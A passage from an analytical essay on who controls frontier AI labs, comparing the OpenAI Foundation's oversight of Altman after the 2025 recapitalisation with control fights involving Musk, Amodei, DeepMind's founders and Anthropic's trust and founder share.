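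None of this shows that Altman hid anything from the committee, since information can fail to reach part-time directors because nobody thinks to send it. Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and receive whatever its members receive, but he will not learn anything there that the executives have not told that board. According to the same review, the Foundation had no known staff devoted to overseeing the company and no chief executive of its own by September 2026. At the trial Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may only have meant that the Foundation does not do research. Even so, it is an odd description from the chairman of an organisation whose main remaining power over the business is a veto on safety grounds.

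### Before and after

The table compares the old structure with the plan that OpenAI abandoned and the one it adopted.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal right | The nonprofit's directors can dismiss the chief executive directly, and only they can remove a director | The nonprofit has a minority shareholder's votes | OpenAI Group's board can dismiss the chief executive; the Foundation appoints and can remove that board's members; shareholders can remove some of them |
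| Information | Directors may inspect the books but depend on executives for most of what they learn | No special access announced | Kolter observes the company's board; the Foundation has access to research, models and staff; the company must publish a yearly report |
| Independence | One board, committed to an independent majority | No requirement | An independent majority, but nine directors sit on both boards |
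| Money | A reported stake of about 2%, and all profits above the investors' caps | A reported $30 billion stake, perhaps 9% to 19% | 26% at closing, and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold; no claim on profits above a cap |
| Final say on releasing a model | The nonprofit's board governs the business, and its safety committee can halt a release | The company decides | The chief executive or a designee decides, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release |

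The recapitalisation weakened the board's general authority over the business. Not For Private Gain calls the result "a significant downgrade" from the old structure but a real improvement on the December plan. The directors kept roughly the same power over safety, and regulators can now enforce it more easily. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available four times a year. In 2023 the attorneys general could intervene, but no outsider had regular meetings of this kind.

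### A rich charity and a share listing

The Foundation is now wealthy, and this affects its independence. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026.

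The Foundation no longer needs to ask donors or executives for money, which should make it harder to intimidate. But nearly all of its wealth is in the company whose chief executive it supervises. If dismissing Altman cut the share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on the equity it held at the end of 2025, over 300 times the $41 million it gave in grants that year. Directors who dismissed him now would have to explain their own charity's loss as well as face angry investors, as the board did in 2023.

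The right to further shares adds to the problem, because it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The critics worry that this gives the safety committee a reason to favor speed when caution would serve the public better. A charity would normally want the people who oversee safety not to have this incentive, though directors who took the mission seriously could ignore it.

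The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that Class N is separate from those shares. But selling would make it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds needed to remove directors, since the Foundation would no longer have ordinary votes to cast against removal.

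A share listing would test the arrangement. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026 (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026), but Altman has since ruled out a listing that year. In a Vanity Fair interview, he promised that after OpenAI goes public "we will still have a nonprofit that governs us". California's terms support that promise, because creating new shares that vote on directors would generally need the Foundation's approval, and weakening Class N would require advance notice to the state. Not For Private Gain still wants OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the safety committee's contract would survive. Bracy and Aguilar also report that California's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, so the state's supervision did not end with the deal.

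Public shareholders would probably make Altman's job harder in some ways, since they can sell their shares, ask questions and sue. But they would also give him a new and stronger argument against dismissal by the Foundation, because he could say it would harm millions of ordinary investors rather than just Microsoft and a few venture funds.

### Altman's shares

The recapitalisation did not give Altman the kind of voting block that many founders use to protect themselves. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he confirmed he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator. If a majority of the directors turned against him, he could not outvote them at a shareholders' meeting.

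He now regrets not taking equity, a decision he called a "big trust-destroying thing". He explained that most people do not think about the world that way. This is plausible, because people wonder what else someone wants when he runs one of the world's most valuable companies for little visible financial reward.

The interviewer then asked whether he did it for power. Altman said that "would be closer to true", and immediately added that he wanted to leave a mark and that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact. An admission like this is stronger evidence than a denial, since it can only hurt him, particularly in a year when he had promised to resist the concentration of power. But "closer to true" is a qualified answer, and he did not say that he wanted to be free of other people's control, which is the part of a power motive that matters most to a board.

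### Which choices were free

The investors' conditions explain the ordinary shares well, but they explain the attempt to end nonprofit control much less well, because the final deal delivered the shares and kept that control in place. By October 2025 the investors had accepted a company in which a charity appoints the entire board. They may have demanded more in 2024 and settled for less once the attorneys general objected. The contracts from that year would show whether they did. If the contracts required only ordinary shares, the attempt to end nonprofit control was the idea of someone at OpenAI.

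The mission does not easily explain the December plan either. A leader who believed that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars had good reason to want a structure investors would understand. He had less reason to want the charity to lose its power to dismiss him, unless he thought the events of 2023 had proved that power too dangerous. Altman may have thought so, and so may directors who had spent a year repairing the damage. Ambition explains the plan at least as well, but the plan would have moved the power to shareholders, with no guarantee that Altman would benefit. The plan is therefore moderate evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted to be free of the charity's control, and weaker evidence that Altman wanted to be free of all oversight.

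OpenAI's acceptance of the attorneys general's terms is very weak evidence of restraint. Refusing would have meant a court fight with two states and put the conditional investments at risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of leaders with a power motive would accept such terms, as would 98% of those without one. Acceptance would then lower the earlier estimate of 30% to about 29%. Taylor (2025) says in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes as a result of its talks with the attorneys general and is better for them. This may be sincere, but OpenAI had not proposed those changes.

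The regulators left OpenAI some freedom, and how it used that freedom is more informative. They required one director, the safety committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board at first, and a second to do so within a year. OpenAI began with only the one required. It said it put everyone else on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance", but a charity that supervises a company needs to be able to disagree with it. All the directors approved the deal, so the choice can't be attributed to Altman alone. But it meant that, to replace the company's board, almost all the Foundation's directors would have to vote against colleagues they served with on both boards, including Altman.

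Christiano's appointment in September 2026 suggests the opposite. OpenAI had said it would meet the one-year deadline by having an existing director give up a company seat. The easy way to comply would have been to move a friendly director. Instead, according to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined as a new director, a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer at the company's board meetings. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. By contrast, the two directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

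Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He holds no equity in OpenAI. Some readers doubted that he would speak out, since when he left the company in 2021 he had signed its standard agreement not to criticise it and had not disclosed this publicly. He replied to them at length, and at least one found his answer reasonable. Others asked whether the committee would be a real check.

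The regulators required a second Foundation-only director, but they did not require the board to choose someone like Christiano, a well-known expert who is publicly worried about the company's technology. In October 2023, Altman had wanted Toner off the board after she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety in print. Three years later, he was on the board that appointed Christiano. How Altman voted and whether he objected are not public, and Christiano has one vote in eleven. Altman's reaction the first time Christiano tries to stop a valuable release will be much stronger evidence than the appointment.

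## How other AI leaders dealt with checks on their control

Altman's conduct is weaker evidence of a power motive if other people in his position did much the same. Most ordinary founders give up control because they need money, but few think they are building something that could decide humanity's future, so the leaders of other AI organisations are closer comparisons. Elon Musk, the founders of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic all had somebody who could overrule them, and all tried to change that.

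### Musk's terms for OpenAI

On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk wrote to his co-founders that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI", and they spent the next six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in response to Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI chose which emails to release, but they include Musk's demands in his own words. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a court copy of the most important exchange, and its wording is almost identical to OpenAI's version.

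Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and the others, told Brockman in early September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60%. In an email the following week, Musk proposed that investors in a round he would dominate should appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would effectively hold three more seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". Under his proposal, the board would grow to about twelve people, or more likely sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world.

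Musk defended this plan at the 2026 trial, telling jurors that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as new investors joined (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026). He compared it to his stake in Tesla, which began as a majority and is now about 15% (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the others had no assurance he would ever give up his majority on the board.

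The emails give some support to both sides. Musk's four seats would have been 57% of a seven-person board, 33% of a board of twelve and 25% of a board of sixteen, which he called his "min comfort level". But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven that means six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every candidate and kept his majority. Any two other directors could also have blocked a candidate. Musk wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, which suggests he was willing to lose a vote as long as he had first approved most of the directors.

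Accounts of Musk's reasons come mostly from his opponents. OpenAI recalls in *The truth Elon left out* that he said he needed full control because he had been "burned by not having it in the past", and that he deserved a majority of the shares and wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If this is accurate, he wanted the shares partly to fund the city and control partly to protect himself, as founders often do after losing a company.

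Ortutay and O'Brien report Altman's most damaging story about Musk. Altman testified that the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control when he died, and that Musk answered that maybe it "should pass to my children", a moment Altman called "particularly hair-raising". The remark fits badly with Musk's promise that his control would soon be diluted, since diluted control would hardly be worth leaving to anyone. But the question assumed that Musk would still be in control when he died, and Altman was testifying against Musk, who wanted a court to remove him.

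### The letter about an "AGI dictatorship"

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, then changed their minds. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk had assured them that he did not want such control, but they answered that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. This objection does not depend on Musk's motive, because even if he was sincere, he could change his mind once he had power.

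They also wrote that Musk had told them he hated being chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. If he wanted the job for that reason, he came close to wanting more power than his other aims required. This is their account of what he said. Musk did not dispute it in his reply, but he did not discuss any other part of the letter either.

Musk had apparently argued that the co-founders had little to fear because their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company close to artificial general intelligence would matter more than any individual. In November 2023, the staff's threat to leave defeated the board's legal power, which supports Musk's argument. However, Musk had presented the ability to leave as a protection against a chief executive, and in this case it protected a chief executive from his supervisors.

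In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote, adding that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they also called him a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, and admitted that he had stood his ground on the question of control when they were ready to ignore it.

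These doubts carry more weight than most later criticism of Altman because Sutskever and Brockman raised them with him directly, six years before the dismissal. But they are questions, not findings, and Altman might have wanted the post to keep Musk, who also wanted it, from getting it. His published reply was one sentence saying that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Musk replied to the letter within nine minutes, according to the time stamps. "This is the final straw," he wrote, and he refused to keep funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. He testified that they had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. Their letter partly supports his account, since they admitted in it that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had driven their decisions.

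Musk then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, where he was already in charge. In January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left the board. Zilis called this a "weird halfway breakup" at the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, she asked him whether she should stay close to the others "to keep information flowing", and he said yes. She joined OpenAI's board in 2020 and testified that from then on she did not discuss her work there with him.

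Musk's departure could mean that he would not take part without control, or that he really thought OpenAI would fail. He kept telling the others it would fail long after he had anything to gain by saying so, and that December he put its chance of mattering, without dramatic change, at "0%. Not 1%." His later conduct at his own companies is more useful evidence, because there he could set the terms himself, and he did not choose to let his control dilute quickly. He founded xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 "concentrated power with Musk", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

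### Amodei's appeal to the board

Dario Amodei tried to use board oversight at OpenAI rather than escape it. *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (Willison, 2023) quotes a New York Times report that the senior scientist who later formed Anthropic, evidently Amodei, went to the board with other researchers to try to push Altman out. They failed and left OpenAI. The Times attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the attempt, so it is much weaker evidence than Musk's emails.

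If the report is right, Altman had some basis for accusing Dario and Daniela Amodei of plotting a coup, because some of his colleagues did want him gone and acted on it. It is unclear whether they acted before or after he accused them. But asking directors to dismiss a chief executive is an ordinary use of a board, not a coup, because the job doesn't belong to the chief executive.

According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei demanded to run all research and to have Brockman dismissed. Getting both would have made him one of the most powerful people in the company. The demands are consistent with distrust of Altman's handling of safety, but also with personal ambition.

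Amodei accepted the board's refusal in the sense that he did not organise a revolt, but he probably could not have organised one. The seven people who went on to found Anthropic were too few to threaten OpenAI's existence, they had no $13 billion investor behind them, and no tender offer depended on their staying. They gave up senior positions at a leading laboratory but gained a company whose rules they could write themselves. His departure therefore shows that he was willing to stop fighting, but not that he was willing to work under somebody else's control.

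### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, sold the London AI laboratory to Google in 2014, which gave Google the power to redirect their research or replace them. The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that the founders had obtained an unusual concession, an agreement that an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built.

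They also spent years negotiating for independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the plans, that they had sought the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, reasoning that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google did not agree, and Hassabis told his staff that spring that the talks were over. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

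The founders were asking to replace their overseer, not to go without one. How much freedom they would have gained depends on who would have chosen the new overseers and whether those people could have dismissed Hassabis. A leader with a power motive would prefer a distant committee to an owner who funds the work, but so would a leader who sincerely feared what a corporation might do with the technology.

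Hassabis stayed after Google refused to give up control of DeepMind. This is some evidence that he could tolerate supervision, although he also needed Google's money and computers. In 2023 Google merged its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind and put him in charge of the combined laboratory, which gave him more authority inside Google than he had when he sought independence.

While Hassabis was arguing that Google should not control his work, some of OpenAI's founders feared what he might do with it. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk in 2017, and they said they shared the concern.

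### Anthropic's founders and their trustees

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with two unusual arrangements for controlling the company. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. The other is a special share held by the founders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the voting powers of the trust and the founders. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Ordinary investors divide the remaining 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues.

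The founders own far less of the company than this suggests. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million shares, and that a different block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic but still 50.1% of the general votes.

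Like Altman's decision to take no shares, the pledge is better evidence about greed than about desire for power, because they arranged to keep their voting power when they give away the wealth.

Special voting shares are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is stronger than many, since new shares can't dilute it and it doesn't depend on how much the founders own. It also gives any one person less control, because a majority of the founders must agree on how to vote the share. Dario Amodei can't use it alone or with only his sister's support. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for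 90 days.

The founders justify their votes by their character and experience. According to Ya Libnan, they describe themselves in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warn investors that their decisions may conflict with financial returns. As evidence, they cite Anthropic's decision not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model especially powerful for cybersecurity. These choices have a financial cost, but a company can also have commercial reasons to concentrate on what it does best.

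Altman's defenders make essentially the same argument, that the right people need protection from others who understand the mission less well. The argument is more persuasive when an independent body can decide that those people are no longer the right ones, so the case for Anthropic's structure depends heavily on the trust.

### How independent the trustees are

The founders deserve some credit for creating the trust at all. The trust was to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). No regulator is known to have demanded this, whereas two attorneys general had to press OpenAI to preserve nonprofit control. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors who could balance shareholders' interests against the public's when decisions had consequences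 far beyond the company. Giving strangers the power to choose most of the board would be substantial evidence against a power motive.

But Stokel-Walker reports that the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the choice of the five trustees "a gamble of sorts". The trustees elect their own successors, so the founders' early influence could last, though it should weaken with each replacement.

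By late October 2026 the trust had four members and an empty seat. The members were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them depends on Anthropic for a reputation, which should make it easier for them to oppose its founders, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

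The trust's power to have Amodei dismissed is indirect, like the OpenAI Foundation's power over Altman. If all three directors elected by the founders' votes supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. Before the listing this was impossible because one of the four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, pointed out in October that the seat had been vacant since a director resigned in May. With three of the six directors, the trust could at most have tied the vote, and Amodei would have kept his job unless he abstained. On matters where he had no conflict of interest, he could break a tie himself. The trust could have filled the seat, so the vacancy shows a lack of urgency among the trustees rather than a plan by the founders.

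The trustees also have no say in daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly requires the board to decide whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

Anthropic has also put an executive in a position to influence who joins its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust still makes the final choice of its own four directors, but although it was meant to supervise the founders, its power gives them a legal basis for taking part in nominations.

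The most serious doubt is whether somebody can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

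Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving this power to people inside the company. He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. Anthropic's employees receive a separate class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters. Stokel-Walker stresses that the structure would be hard to change because several groups would have to agree.

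If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules allow for something close to the staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. Employees are a check on founders they distrust, but a poor one on a popular founder whose dismissal would cost them money. Such a founder would already be the hardest for a trust to remove.

### Common incentives or a common type

The table compares the four cases with Altman's in 2023.

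| | Check at stake | What the leader asked for | Reason given | What the leader gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2017–2018 | His co-founders' consent | Most of the shares, four board seats and the top job | Bad experiences without control; money for Mars | His role at OpenAI | He left and later founded xAI |
| Amodei, 2020 | Altman's authority over him | Altman's removal | Distrust of Altman | A senior job | He left and co-founded Anthropic |
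| DeepMind's founders, about 2015–2021 | Google's ownership | Independence under a different overseer | No single company should control powerful AI | Nothing known | Google refused, and Hassabis stayed |
| Anthropic's founders, 2026 | Outside shareholders' votes | 50.1% of general votes | Stewardship of the mission | The choice of most directors; 80% of their shares, by pledge | They got the votes |
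| Altman, 2023 | The directors' removal right | His job back and new directors | Saving the company | His board seat for a few months | He returned |

These leaders had different aims and often distrusted one another, yet all of them wanted more freedom from the people who could overrule them. Their shared belief that somebody would build artificial general intelligence, and that the wrong person might control it, may explain this. Musk feared Hassabis; Sutskever and Brockman feared both men; and Amodei distrusted Altman. Anyone who reasons this way has a reason to seek control even if they don't enjoy it. But founding an AI company may also attract people who want power, and they would find this reasoning especially convincing.

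Four cases can do little to settle whether AI leaders seek more freedom because of their situation or their character, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that the situation leads 80% of AI leaders to seek more freedom, whatever their character. The chance that four leaders picked at random would all do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Now suppose instead that it depends on character, and that 80% of AI leaders have a strong power motive. If 95% of those leaders and 20% of the others seek more freedom, the overall share is 0.76 + 0.04, which is again 80%. The chance for four leaders is again 41%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the four cases favor neither explanation.

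These four leaders are also not a random sample. They are well known because they fought over control, and there are no leaked emails about founders who quietly accepted a strong board. A fair test would cover every AI laboratory above a certain size, including those whose leaders never asked for special terms.

Following one person through different positions looks more promising. In November 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that the bylaws should require OpenAI to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. In 2017 he resisted Musk's demand for control. By 2023 he was in charge, and his directors were complaining that he misled them about safety reviews. Amodei wanted a board to dismiss a chief executive in 2020, and six years later he was a chief executive with a share in the controlling vote. Both men seem to have valued checks more when they applied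 to somebody else. This fits the idea that position shapes conduct, but it also fits a lasting wish for power, since a person who wants power has reason to limit his rivals.

Musk asked for far more formal control in 2017 than Altman sought, and Anthropic's founders hold votes that Altman has never had. Altman stands out instead for how his critics say he dealt with his supervisors. The directors who dismissed him accuse him of deceiving them, whereas Musk put his demands in writing to the people they affected, and Anthropic's founders disclosed their voting rights to investors before selling them shares.

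That difference may be partly due to Musk's lawsuit, which made OpenAI's leaders answer questions about their supervisors that Amodei and Hassabis have not had to answer about theirs. The lack of comparable accusations against Amodei and Hassabis is therefore only weak evidence that they behaved better.
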